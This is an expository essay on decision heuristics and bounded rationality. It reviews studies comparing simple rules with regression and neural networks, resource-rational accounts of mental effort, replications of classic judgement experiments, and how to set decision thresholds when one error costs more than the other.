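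Simple rules have their clearest advantage when there are very few cases to learn from. Katsikopoulos and colleagues used 19 of the 20 data sets and trained the methods on two to ten objects. Tallying was slightly ahead with two objects, and take-the-best with the original numbers was best from three to ten. It reached 74% accuracy with seven objects, while regression needed nine to overtake even tallying. These samples were much too small to reveal the correct ranking of the cues, but the accuracy of take-the-best correlated only weakly with how well a sample ranked them (never above 0.2). It correlated much more strongly with how many cue directions the sample got right (0.6 to 0.7 with two objects).

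The small samples also help answer the objection that take-the-best is simple only because someone has already done the hard work of ranking the cues. Even if ranking nine cues for 83 German cities takes 30,627 comparisons, as critics calculated, a learner who gets close to the best possible score from seven objects doesn't need to make them.

Later comparisons covered more data sets, and the simple rules lost their overall lead. Şimşek and Buckmann used 63 data sets with between 13 and 601 objects each. When the methods learned from half of the objects, the average scores were 74.7% for logistic regression (a form of regression that predicts categories), 74.6% for decision trees, 74.3% for take-the-best, 73.4% for using a single cue, and 72.5% for tallying. With very few training examples, tallying did best. *Decision Heuristics for Comparison* (2017) compared simple rules with stronger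 methods, including random forests, which combine many decision trees. Across 56 data sets, the simple rules were a few percentage points behind the best method on average, though on many data sets they did best at some or all sample sizes.

Experienced managers often assume that a customer who hasn't bought anything for nine months won't buy again. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that this rule identified inactive customers more accurately than a sophisticated statistical model. They also describe a test of the "1/N" rule, which divides money equally among the available investments. The test compared 1/N with 14 optimising models on seven investment problems, and each model had ten years of past data to learn from. 1/N ranked first on one measure of risk-adjusted return and fifth on another, and no model consistently beat it. Harry Markowitz, who won a Nobel prize for work on the optimal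 portfolio, used 1/N for his own retirement savings.

### When simple rules do better

Gigerenzer's group calls a rule ecologically rational if it suits the environment in which someone uses it. On this view, take-the-best is accurate or inaccurate only relative to a particular environment. *Cognitive success*, a philosophical paper from 2014, reviews theoretical results that support this view. These results go back to David Hume and show that no method of predicting new cases from old ones is best in every possible world.

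Simple rules do best when data are scarce or noisy, because variance is then the largest part of the error a learner can control. One early study found that tallying tended to succeed when the cues together explained no more than half the variation in the outcome, there were no more than ten objects per cue, and the cues were correlated. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, reanalysed house-price data and found that take-the-best predicted better than regression after 20 training cases but worse after 100.

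Take-the-best loses little by skipping later cues if they mostly repeat the first. It also works well when the ranking is so steep that the lower cues combined can't outweigh a higher one. In the table of cities, a validity of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and the other three cues have odds of 4, 2.33 and 1.5 to 1. If the cues are independent, these odds multiply, so the three lesser cues together give odds of 14 to 1 and can't outweigh the football team. The airport and railway together give 3.5 to 1 and can't outweigh the university. Take-the-best is then optimal for these cities, even though it ignores evidence. But if the university's validity were 75%, its odds would be only 3 to 1, and the airport and railway should decide between A and B.

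Such favourable patterns are common. Şimşek examined 51 natural environments in 2013 and found that cue weights often fell so steeply that the less important cues together could not outweigh a more important one. One option was also often at least as good as the other on every cue. In that case, any rule that correctly treats each cue as counting for or against an option will choose well.

However, a favourable pattern of cues doesn't guarantee that take-the-best will succeed. Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment with independent, steeply ranked cues, where take-the-best has no statistical bias. The altered version of the rule predicted better there because it had less variance. In another environment, where the cues were as strongly related to the outcome as possible but differed in how often they distinguished two options, take-the-best predicted better.

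Simple rules can also do better in a changing environment, because old data become misleading. Suppose the bus was 14 minutes late on average when the second passenger observed it for sixteen days, and a new timetable has since cut the average to 10. The sample mean now has an expected squared error of 18.25, made up of a squared bias of 16 and a variance of 2.25, while the guess of 8 still has a squared error of 4. Change favours simple rules only if their assumptions stay accurate for longer than the data do. If the new timetable had cut the average delay to 1 minute, the guess of 8 would also be far off, and the passenger who always makes it would need to notice the change and revise it.

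Complex methods do better when data are plentiful, the environment is stable, and the outcome depends on many cues of similar importance or on how the cues combine. Very complex models can predict the three-dimensional structure of proteins, for example, as Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) note in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* But they see little evidence that complex models predict better than a few important variables whether offenders will reoffend or how the lives of children in fragile families will turn out.

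The fragile families data came from a 15-year study that recorded 12,942 features for 4,242 families. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) points out that there were few families for so many features, which may be why machine learning did poorly. Inaccurate or incomplete data could also explain it, so the result doesn't prove that no method could ever beat a simple rule.

Ecological rationality is a less impressive idea if we can tell only afterwards which rule suits which environment. *Simple Regression Models* (2017) tested methods of predicting numerical values on 60 data sets. Equal weights and other simple methods routinely beat state-of-the-art ones, especially when there was little data. On nearly every data set at least one simple method predicted well, but none did so on all of them. Someone facing a new problem therefore has to work out which method to use, and the more data that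 takes, the smaller the advantage of a method that needs little data.

### The Bayesian objection

Parpart and colleagues accept that simple rules can beat regression but deny that ignoring information is ever the best policy. Their argument is about priors, the assumptions a learner makes before seeing the data. Ordinary regression in effect has no prior and relies entirely on the sample, while a simple rule has an infinitely strong prior that no amount of data can change. A learner can do better than both with a prior of moderate strength.

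In the bus example, a third passenger could give the observed average a weight of 4/13 after four days and the guess of 8 a weight of 9/13. The squared error would be (9/13)² × 4 + (4/13)² × 9, or about 2.8, compared with 4 for the guess alone and 9 for the average alone. After sixteen days, the best weight on the average is 0.64 and the error is about 1.4. The third passenger uses all the data at every stage without giving them too much weight.

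Parpart and colleagues proved that tallying and take-the-best are extreme cases of this kind. For tallying, they began with a regression that was given the direction of every cue and a prior that the weights are small. As that prior becomes stronger, the weights shrink towards zero and become more nearly equal. Only their relative sizes affect a comparison, so in the limit the regression makes the same choices as tallying. To get take-the-best, they varied how much a model accounts for the overlap between cues. They then ran both models on the 20 data sets that had made the simple rules famous. In every data set, a prior of intermediate strength predicted best.

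*Can machines learn weak signals* provides further support by comparing ways of predicting economic outcomes from many weak cues. Ridge regression keeps all the cues but shrinks their weights, and it can predict better than always guessing zero. Lasso drops many of the cues and fails to beat that baseline.

Gigerenzer and Brighton therefore showed less-is-more effects only against the complex strategies they tested, and Parpart and colleagues found other complex strategies that do better. This also resolves the apparent conflict with Good's theorem, because more data harm only a learner who gives them too much weight.

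The best reply is that someone has to choose the strength of the prior. The third passenger's weights depend on knowing that the guess of 8 is typically off by about 2 minutes. If the average delay were 18 minutes, the same weights would give a squared error of about 49 after four days, compared with 9 from simply averaging. Parpart and colleagues tried a range of strengths and saw which did best on the test cases, but a learner with 20 cases has to choose one in advance. They also acknowledge that the intermediate models might require too much computation for a brain, in which case simple rules could be a good approximation.

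*Robust priors for regularized regression* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love, 2020) later combined the two approaches. A heuristic supplies the starting weights for a regression, and the data then adjust them. Ordinary ridge regression pulls every weight towards zero, even when a factor probably matters, as builders' experience does for the quality of a house. On the 20 data sets, with 50 training pairs, ridge regression did worse when this pull was very strong. Regressions based on tallying and take-the-best did well at every strength, because even the strongest pull only returned the weights to those of a sensible rule. Starting weights taken from a scrambled regression did not have this advantage. The heuristics therefore seem to contain knowledge about typical environments.

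Two recent papers suggest that sophisticated inference can lead to a simple rule. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) trained models on thousands of realistic decision problems written by a language model. Some models were given the ranking of the cues, some were given the cues' directions, and some were given neither. In each situation, the models learned the same heuristics that people use, without being programmed to use them.

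*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) offers a proof that an agent unsure how reliable its cues are should take them in order of validity and stop early, as take-the-best does. In 26,696 simulated comparisons that met the proof's conditions, the agent and take-the-best never disagreed. But the agent minimises a quantity called expected free energy rather than its error rate, so the result doesn't refute Parpart and colleagues.

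### Simple rules against today's large models

The number of parts in a model is a poor guide to its variance. Dubova and colleagues, including Gigerenzer, describe recent research in which models with more adjustable parameters than data points still predict new cases reliably. Yet modern neural networks trained on enormous data sets have had trouble replacing simple rules in one active area of biology.

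Biologists want to predict how a cell will respond when they turn particular genes up or down. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven neural networks, including five "foundation models" trained beforehand on data from large collections of cells. They trained the networks on experiments that turned up 100 single genes and 62 pairs of genes, then used them to predict the effects of 62 other pairs. Adding together the effects of turning up each gene separately, without learning from any pairs, gave substantially more accurate predictions than any of the seven networks.

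The additive rule can't predict interactions between genes, so it is statistically biased wherever they interact. But Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found only 5,035 interactions among 124,000 possible, or about 4%. The rule's assumption was usually right, and the networks made larger errors by trying to learn the exceptions.

For single genes missing from the training data, no neural network consistently predicted effects better than a simple linear model, or even better than assuming that every gene would have the average effect. *Systema* (2025) likewise found that simple averages did about as well as established methods on ten data sets. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* (2026) covers a related task, predicting how unfamiliar groups of cells will respond to a stimulus, and reports that a method without a neural network did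 about as well as deep models on four data sets.

The dispute continues, and the 2026 review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* reports that foundation models do better on some measures in newer tests. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also used only four data sets, all from cancer cells. Their most accurate method for unfamiliar single genes was a linear model already trained on similar experiments on other cells, while training on large general collections of cells had helped very little.

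## How people trade accuracy against effort

Adding single-gene effects together would have predicted better than the neural networks even if computing took no effort. In everyday judgement, by contrast, more thought would usually improve the answer, but not by enough to justify the time and effort.

### Good enough

Simon's satisficing house-hunter takes the first house that meets a set standard, which can be the best policy available. In an invented example, houses are spread evenly in value from 0 to 100, and each viewing takes time and trouble worth 2 units. A buyer who takes the first house worth at least 80 will, on average, view five houses and get one worth 90, for a net value of 80. A buyer who views twenty houses and picks the best gets one worth about 95 on average, but the viewings take up 40 units, leaving about 55.

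The best standard is 80 because the expected gain from one more viewing then equals the 2 units that the viewing uses up. A buyer who could have a house worth 80 has a one in five chance of finding a better one next time, and it would be better by 10 on average, so the expected gain is 2 units. If each viewing used up 8 units, the best standard would drop to 60.

This calculation requires the buyer to know how houses vary, which Simon's buyer usually doesn't. Real searchers have to adjust their standards as they go. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) cites a proof that satisficing with an adjustable standard is optimal for certain problems in which gathering information uses up resources. It also reports planning experiments in which people lowered their standards as they gathered more information, as a model of the best strategy had predicted.

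### The best procedure for a limited mind

Resource rationality extends this reasoning from searching the world to thinking. Lieder (2020) defines it as using the mental strategies that make the best possible use of limited time and brainpower. In simplified form, the best procedure h is the one that maximises

expected value of the result of h − expected cost of running h

where h can be any procedure the brain is able to run. The cost includes the time and attention that the procedure takes away from later decisions.

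Suppose someone chooses between two answers by recalling independent clues, or mental samples, and going with the majority. Each sample is right 70% of the time. A right answer earns 10 points, and each sample subtracts 0.3. With three samples, the chance that all are right is 0.343 and the chance that exactly two are right is 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time.

| Samples | Majority is right | Expected earnings | Cost of thinking | Net |
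|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 7.00 | 0.30 | 6.70 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 7.84 | 0.90 | 6.94 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 8.37 | 1.50 | 6.87 |
| 7 | 87.4% | 8.74 | 2.10 | 6.64 |

Three samples are best, although seven would be more accurate. If a right answer earned 20, seven would be best. If time pressure doubled the cost of each sample to 0.6, the person should take one. So the theory predicts that people will think more when the stakes rise and less when time is short.

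Working out the best number of samples also takes thought, probably more than the original question did. Lieder and Griffiths argue that people rarely do this calculation and instead use procedures, supplied by evolution, learning and imitation, that work well on average. Even a resource-rational person will therefore sometimes think too little and sometimes too much. This makes the theory more believable, but harder to test with a single bad decision.

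### How few samples are enough?

In the table, more samples would eventually bring accuracy close to 100%. Extra samples help much less when they come from a person's own uncertain beliefs. If someone's evidence makes an answer 70% likely to be right, no amount of thinking will make them right more than 70% of the time. One sample from that belief gives the right answer 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and three give it about 61% of the time. With the same earnings and costs as before, one sample nets 5.50 and three net 5.24, so taking one sample is now best.

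Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, worked out this trade-off for decisions in general. If there are two possible answers and every degree of support for each is equally likely, a guess is right 50% of the time. One sample raises that to about 67%, three to 70%, and unlimited sampling only to 75%. If a right answer gains one point, a wrong one loses one, and the aim is to score as many points as possible in a fixed time, one sample is best unless acting takes around ten times as long as drawing a sample. Smarter stopping rules, such as quitting once one answer has a clear lead, result in nearly the same amount of thinking.

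Vul and colleagues think people do decide this way. When experimenters asked how long a cake would bake in total if it had already been in the oven for 45 minutes, the typical answer was close to the best estimate from real baking times. Individual answers, though, were scattered in much the same pattern as the real times, as if each person had imagined one or two cakes and stopped. The scatter could also mean that each person remembered only one or two cakes, in which case more thought wouldn't have helped. But Vul and colleagues cite experiments in which the errors in one person's repeated guesses were independent, which suggests that people had more to draw on than they used the first time.

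Small samples are a poor guide to rare dangers. If a path has a snake on one trip in twenty, someone who recalls ten trips at random will recall no snake about 60% of the time. In experiments, people who learn the odds from experience tend to give rare outcomes too little weight, and so do bees that have visited only a few flowers. Saving effort can therefore lead to too many misses, the opposite of what the asymmetry argument recommends when a miss is the worse error.

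People who have time to consider only a few possible outcomes can sample the most important ones more often. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* proposes that people remember extreme events so easily because considering them is a good use of limited time. A driver who can imagine only a few outcomes of a trip should probably include a crash, although this may make crashes seem more common than they are.

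### The classic experiments

Kahneman and Tversky became famous for finding errors in people's judgment, but they also thought the rules that produced those errors saved effort. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) calls these rules, or heuristics, "highly economical and usually effective". In the three it describes, people judge probability by resemblance (representativeness), judge frequency by how easily examples come to mind (availability), or start from a number and adjust it (anchoring).

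*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment on representativeness in which volunteers read short personality sketches of people from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. Some volunteers were told that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. The odds that a given sketch described an engineer should have been 5.44 times as high for volunteers told the first mixture, but both sets of volunteers gave almost the same answers. One sketch, of a well-liked and capable man called Dick, contained nothing that indicated his profession. Volunteers put the chance that he was an engineer at 50%, whichever mixture they had been told about. When they had no sketch, they correctly answered 70% or 30%.

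Kahneman and Tversky asked students which of two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and one with about 15, would have more days in a year when over 60% of the babies were boys. Of 95 students, 53 said about the same, and the rest split evenly between the two hospitals. The small hospital should have about 55 such days and the large one about 25, because small samples vary more. Judging by resemblance to the usual half-and-half split is quick, but it ignores sample size.

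In a 1973 experiment on availability, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K and R, appeared more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Words are easier to recall by their first letter than by their third, and most people chose the first position for a majority of the letters, although all five are more common in the third.

In an experiment on anchoring, volunteers watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimates were 25 and 45, respectively. In another experiment, school students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first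 few numbers and then ran out of time, so this looks like a clear case of too little adjustment.

Most of the basic results have held up well in replications. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated four anchoring questions with more than 6,000 people and found larger effects than the original experiments had. It put the anchors in the questions, for instance by telling some people that Mount Everest is higher than 2,000 feet, so the result is weaker evidence about irrelevant anchors such as numbers from a wheel. FORRT's *Availability* records a successful replication of the letter task in 2016 with about 2,900 people. In the "Linda" problem, people read a description that makes Linda sound like a feminist, and they tend to rate "bank teller and feminist" as more likely than "bank teller", which it can't be. A preregistered experiment by Cheng, Fong and colleagues, with 1,032 people in total,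 again supported this effect.

The explanations have done less well. The letter task used five unusual letters, and when other psychologists asked about a wider range, people mostly tracked the true proportions, though they overestimated low frequencies and underestimated high ones. This suggests they had a rough sense of the frequencies and weren't simply searching their memories for words. The evidence from experiments on ease of retrieval, which try to show that the feeling of easy recall itself changes judgements, is weaker still. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that journals' preference for positive results could explain all 200 significant findings, and notes that the only registered replication is consistent with this.

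Attempts to repeat the engineer and lawyer experiment have had mixed results, perhaps because volunteers don't always believe the sketches were picked at random. In a 1988 experiment, volunteers who drew the sketches from an urn themselves paid more attention to the base rates. In *The Representativeness Heuristic Revisited*, Rahal (2024) approved a plan to rerun the whole 1973 series, which includes this problem, with about 800 online volunteers. One reviewer worried about how experienced such volunteers are. In the reviewer's own data, the typical person had already taken part in more than 1,700 studies.

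### Easier numbers, better beliefs

If people neglect base rates partly because combining them with other evidence is hard work, making the work easier should help. In the standard test, 1% of women have breast cancer, a mammogram detects 80% of cancers, and 9.6% of healthy women also test positive. What is the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer? Many people say something near 80%. The correct answer is

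(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 7.8%

Suppose that out of every 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage call counts like these natural frequencies, because they are what someone would get by counting cases. In 1995 they gave students 15 problems of this kind. The students reasoned correctly in 16% of cases when the problems used probabilities and 46% when they used natural frequencies.

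The counts already include the base rate, since only 10 of the women have cancer, so the solver has one fewer number to combine. Frequencies without this structure, such as "80 out of every 100 women with cancer" next to "96 out of every 1,000 without it", help much less. This favours the explanation that the arithmetic is easier over the explanation that evolution gave us a special sense for frequencies.

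A 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found a smaller benefit, with correct answers rising from about 4% to 24%. That is still a large improvement for a change of wording, but three quarters of people gave wrong answers even with the easy version. Effort is therefore only part of the problem, since many people don't see which numbers to compare and won't work it out by thinking longer.

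### Choosing the name you know

The recognition heuristic uses even less information. Someone who has heard of only one of two cities guesses that it is the larger one. Daniel Goldstein and Gigerenzer reported in 2002 that German students did better than American students at picking the larger of San Diego and San Antonio, because many of the Germans had heard only of San Diego, which was larger.

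Knowing less can sometimes help. Take ten cities, which make 45 pairs. Suppose recognition gives the right answer 80% of the time when a person knows only one name in a pair, and the person's other knowledge gives the right answer 60% of the time when both names are familiar. Someone who recognises five cities uses recognition on 25 pairs, relies on other knowledge for 10 and guesses on 10, and so gets 31 right on average, or 69%. Someone who recognises all ten can't use recognition on any pair and gets 60%. The result depends on recognition being the better clue and staying just as good as people learn more names. It doesn't conflict with Good's theorem, because an ideal agent who learned the other five names would remember which ones had been familiar first.

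People don't always rely on recognition. In 2003 Daniel Oppenheimer found that students often judged invented foreign-sounding cities to be larger than nearby towns they recognised and knew to be small. The heuristic has also done poorly in its most publicised use, picking shares in well-known companies. An early experiment found that portfolios chosen this way beat professional fund managers, but Karlan (2021), in *Reasoning with heuristics*, notes that two later attempts did not replicate the result.

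Karlan also argues that recognition is mainly a way to guess well when someone has to answer and can't find out more. Someone can choose San Diego because they recognize it without firmly believing that it is larger. This seems right, and it affects how we interpret many experiments on heuristics, because a forced choice between two answers shows which one a person picked but not how confident they were.

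### Time pressure and stakes

People change how they decide when time is short. In a 1988 experiment, John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson hid the details of several gambles behind boxes on a screen to track what people looked at. With 25 seconds to decide, people worked faster and looked at a smaller share of the information. With 15 seconds, they also shifted toward comparing the gambles one feature at a time instead of evaluating each gamble as a whole.

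Higher stakes have the opposite effect in some tasks. Suppose a light appears on the left 70% of the time. Many people predict "left" on about 70% of trials, as if they based each prediction on a single sample from memory, and are right 58% of the time. They would be right 70% of the time if they always predicted "left". Lieder and Griffiths report that people move towards always choosing the better option as the payment rises, which fits the prediction that larger rewards justify more samples.

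The theory has also predicted a strategy before anyone had observed it. A computer program searched for the best way to choose among bets when people have to click to reveal the payoffs. When the stakes were low and one outcome was much more likely than the rest, it found a strategy that combines satisficing with take-the-best. The person checks only what each bet pays for the most likely outcome and accepts the first payoff that is high enough. In a follow-up experiment, people used this strategy on the problems where it was best. This is better evidence for the theory than an explanation of a known bias, because the theorists couldn't have adjusted their assumptions to fit the result.

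But more effort doesn't always make people more accurate. Tversky and Kahneman found that paying people for accuracy did not reduce the anchoring effect of the wheel. In 2023 Benjamin Enke, Uri Gneezy and others published an experiment with 1,236 students in Nairobi, some of whom could earn more than a month's income by answering well. The large rewards made students spend about 40% longer on the problems, which included tests of anchoring and base-rate neglect, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all. These students were willing to think harder, so a desire to save effort is unlikely to explain their mistakes. More likely, they put more work into a method that couldn't produce the right answer.

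### Acting on one model, believing in two

*Model Uncertainty* (Musolff and Zimmermann, 2025) tested whether people who simplify a decision also simplify their beliefs. Participants estimated the value of eight fictitious companies. One of two formulas gave the true values, and a clue that was right 65% of the time indicated which one. If the formula indicated by the clue gave 80 and the other gave 40, for example, the best estimate was 66 (0.65 × 80 + 0.35 × 40). Some participants saw both formulas' results already worked out, while others had to calculate them.

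The main analysis covered 230 people who had solved both practice problems. In the harder version, 80% of estimates used the result of the favoured formula as if it were certainly correct, compared with 59% in the easier one. Mouse tracking showed that most people in the harder version looked almost only at the favoured formula's inputs. The same pattern appeared when participants bid for companies instead of estimating their value. People also tended to pick a single formula when both were equally likely.

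But when Musolff and Zimmermann asked how likely the favoured formula was to be correct, the average answers were about 71% in the harder version and 68% in the easier one, which was not a statistically significant difference. A looser sample, which included people who had solved only one practice problem, showed some sign of stronger beliefs in the harder version. Overall, people acted as if they were certain even though they said they weren't, so their choices were biased while their beliefs were hardly distorted.

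In the example with 80 and 40, ignoring the second formula and answering 80 instead of 66 would reduce the chance of a $10 bonus by about 2 percentage points, which is worth 20 cents. But only one participant in ten could win a bonus, and it depended on one randomly chosen answer, so the expected loss was about a quarter of a cent. Few people would do extra arithmetic for that. Still, saving effort can't easily explain why 59% of estimates ignored the second result when it was already on the screen. It also doesn't explain why people in the harder version were more confident that their estimates were the best possible.

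The belief result has a weakness too. Participants had been told that the clue was right 65% of the time, so they could give a reasonable answer by repeating that number. Their answers show that they remembered the uncertainty, but not that they were thinking about it when they valued the companies.

### When every error looks optimal

Theorists can justify almost any behavior if they choose the cost of thinking after observing it. If they know only how many samples a person took, they can always find a cost per sample that makes that number optimal. In the earlier table, taking one sample is a mistake if each costs 0.3 but optimal if each costs 0.5, and taking seven is optimal if each costs 0.15.

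Modellers have even more freedom in choosing what counts as effort. *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference* (Prat-Carrabin, Meyniel and colleagues, 2021) models someone estimating how often a coin lands heads. The model balances staying close to the Bayesian benchmark against avoiding beliefs that take the brain more effort. If precise beliefs take more effort, the person gradually forgets old flips and overestimates small probabilities. If believing that the world is unpredictable takes more effort, the person underestimates small probabilities. When this second kind of effort is large, the model predicts that someone watching a fair coin will spend, on average, about 82% of the experiment convinced that it favours one particular side. Both assumptions sound plausible, but they predict opposite errors, so the claim that the brain saves effort predicts neither error until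 someone specifies what takes effort.

Lieder and Griffiths reply that researchers must base the limits they assume on evidence or test them. Researchers can do this in several ways before they see the results. They can set the cost directly, by charging for each piece of information or by paying per correct answer within a fixed time. They can also measure a limit in one task and use it to predict behaviour in another. For example, one model used people's memory capacity, the time needed to look up a forgotten item and the penalty for getting it wrong to predict how many items they would try to memorise. Researchers can also predict how behaviour will change without knowing the exact size of the limit. In 2018 Lieder, Griffiths and others varied the penalties for time and for error in an estimation task. People adjusted further from the anchor when the penalty for error was higher, and less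 far when the penalty for time was higher.

With costs fixed in this way, the theory's predictions can be wrong, and sometimes they are. In one kind of experiment, people judge whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right and earn points for each correct answer, so there is a best moment to stop looking. Lieder and Griffiths report that people gather too much information before deciding. In planning experiments, people achieved about 86% of the best possible balance between good decisions and time spent, and matched the best strategy about 55% of the time.

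Lieder and Griffiths accept that people aren't perfectly resource-rational, and say they use optimality to find out how the mind works. When a prediction fails, their procedure lets researchers revise the assumed cognitive limits and try again. The original objection then applies again, because enough revisions will make almost any model fit.

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, defends these revisions by comparing them to research on gravity, where gaps between predicted and observed orbits led to new discoveries. *A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis* gives a formal argument for starting with the optimal model and adding limits step by step. The comparison with gravity is a good one, but it also shows a risk. Astronomers proposed an unseen planet to explain the odd motion of Uranus, and then found Neptune. They proposed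 another to explain the odd motion of Mercury, but never found it, because the theory of gravity itself needed changing. A mental cost proposed to explain one bias is likewise unconfirmed until someone detects it in a different task.

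## Where to set the threshold when one error costs more

Even a reasoner with no need to save effort would raise many false alarms if misses did enough harm. We can work out how readily such a reasoner should act from the probability of the threat and the error-cost ratio, using a few lines of algebra.

### The threshold rule

Let p be the probability that a threat is present. Let F be the harm done by a false alarm and M the harm done by a miss, each measured against the right action in the same situation. Acting is a mistake only if there is no threat, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × F. Holding back is a mistake only if there is one, so its expected loss is p × M. Acting is therefore better when

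p × M > (1 − p) × F

Dividing both sides by F, and writing z for the error-cost ratio M/F, turns this into p × z > 1 − p. Solving for p gives the rule:

act when p > 1/(1 + z)

| Error-cost ratio (z) | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 99 | 1% |

Most of the fall in the threshold comes from small asymmetries. Raising z from 1 to 4 lowers the threshold by 30 percentage points, and raising it from 4 to 19 lowers it by only 15 more. Any further increase in z, however large, can lower it by at most another 5. The rule therefore matters even when a miss is far from catastrophic. If a miss is just twice as bad as a false alarm, it can make sense to act on something that is probably false.

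*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes how Pauker and Kassirer derived a version of the rule for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Let B be how much better off treatment makes a sick patient, and H how much worse off it makes a healthy one. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H). B is the harm of a miss and H is the harm of a false alarm, so B/H is z.

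These thresholds have often looked implausibly far from the ones doctors use. Djulbegovic and colleagues think one reason is double counting, which happens when the "disease" is the event the treatment is meant to prevent. For instance, a patient who has had a blood clot may take blood thinners to avoid another, and the risk of a new clot should then be counted only once. Suppose the drug prevents 80% of new clots but causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients. If the patient thinks a clot and a bleed are equally bad, the drug is worth taking when the risk of a new clot is above 2.5% (0.02/0.8). If the patient thinks a bleed is twice as bad as a clot, the threshold is 5%.

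The best threshold can also vary from case to case. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, considers a bank that can refuse a credit card purchase. Refusing a fraudulent purchase is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing an honest one loses it $20 by annoying the customer. Approving an honest purchase earns 2% of the price, while approving a fraudulent one loses the whole price. Compared with the correct decision, a miss on a $1,000 purchase costs the bank $1,020 and a false alarm costs it $40. That makes z 25.5, so the bank should refuse if the chance of fraud is above 3.8%. For a $100 purchase, the threshold is 15.5%.

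### Measuring the two errors

z depends on how much worse each error is than a correct judgement, which includes the reward missed as well as the penalty. In *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, Lynn and Barrett (2014) simulate someone who judges from a face whether another person is angry. In one version, every correct judgement earns 10 points, a false alarm loses 15 and a miss loses 1. A false alarm is therefore 25 points worse than the correct answer and a miss is 11 points worse. This makes z 11/25, or 0.44, so the person should judge a face angry only when the probability of anger is above 69%. It is easy to count only the penalties, which would wrongly give a z of 1/15 and a threshold of 94%.

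Half of the simulated faces were angry. Setting the threshold to maximize correct judgements gave 84% accuracy and 7.1 points per face. Setting it to maximize points lowered accuracy to 82% but raised the score to 7.5 points per face.

Elkan objects to measuring the cost of each mistake against the right decision. In the example, a bank gains 1 unit when a customer repays a loan and loses 5 when the customer doesn't. By this measure, refusing a good customer costs 1, lending to a bad one costs 5, and correct decisions cost nothing. Two such banks have four customers each. The first has two good customers and two bad ones, and it lends to one of each and refuses the other two. The second lends to four good customers. The second bank ends up 8 units richer, but the first bank's mistakes account for only 6 of those units.

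Elkan's arithmetic is right, but the missing 2 units arise because the second bank has two more good customers, which no lending decision can change. For any single application, both ways of counting give the same rule, which is to lend if the chance of default is below one in six. Measuring mistakes against the right decision therefore works for choosing a threshold, but not for comparing how well two banks did.

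### Two overlapping curves

The rule assumes the probability is known, but people usually start with a base rate and some ambiguous evidence. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with glaucoma, an eye disease that tends to raise the pressure inside the eye. In its simplified example, pressures range from 0 to 40 in normal eyes and from 10 to 50 in eyes with glaucoma, so any reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A reading of 30 is about twice as common in eyes with glaucoma as in normal ones, and a reading of 20 is about half as common.

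Those figures of 2 and 1/2 are likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the thing is present, divided by the probability of the same evidence if it is absent. By the rules of probability, the odds of glaucoma after a reading are the odds before it multiplied by the reading's likelihood ratio. Expressed in odds, the threshold rule is to act when the odds are better than 1 to z. Putting these together gives the signal-detection form of the rule:

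act when the likelihood ratio > (odds against presence before the evidence) / z

Suppose one patient in ten has glaucoma, so the odds against it are 9 to 1. If the two errors were equally bad, a doctor should act only on readings at least nine times as common in eyes with glaucoma as in healthy eyes. If a miss were 18 times as bad as a false alarm, a likelihood ratio of 1/2 would be enough, so the doctor should act on a reading of 20 even though it is twice as common in healthy eyes.

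It's easy to confuse a likelihood ratio with the odds, as Haselton and Nettle do in their snake example. With one snake for every nine sticks and a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is a likelihood ratio of 9/50, or 0.18. At that threshold, the evidence is over five times more likely without a snake than with one, and the absence of a snake is 50 times more likely than its presence. Haselton and Nettle say instead that the absence is over five times more likely. (They also give a threshold of 0.82 for a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm, but their assumptions make it 0.90.) Neither mistake harms their argument, and the corrected odds make it more striking.

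Signal detection theory usually represents the evidence with two bell curves, one for cases where the thing to be detected is absent and one for cases where it is present. The curves overlap because evidence is noisy. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, traces this idea to Gustav Fechner, a nineteenth-century pioneer of experimental psychology. Fechner proposed that random variation in the nervous system makes the same weight feel slightly heavier or lighter each time someone lifts it. The lighter of two weights will therefore sometimes feel heavier, and a person who says so is reporting a real sensation rather than guessing.

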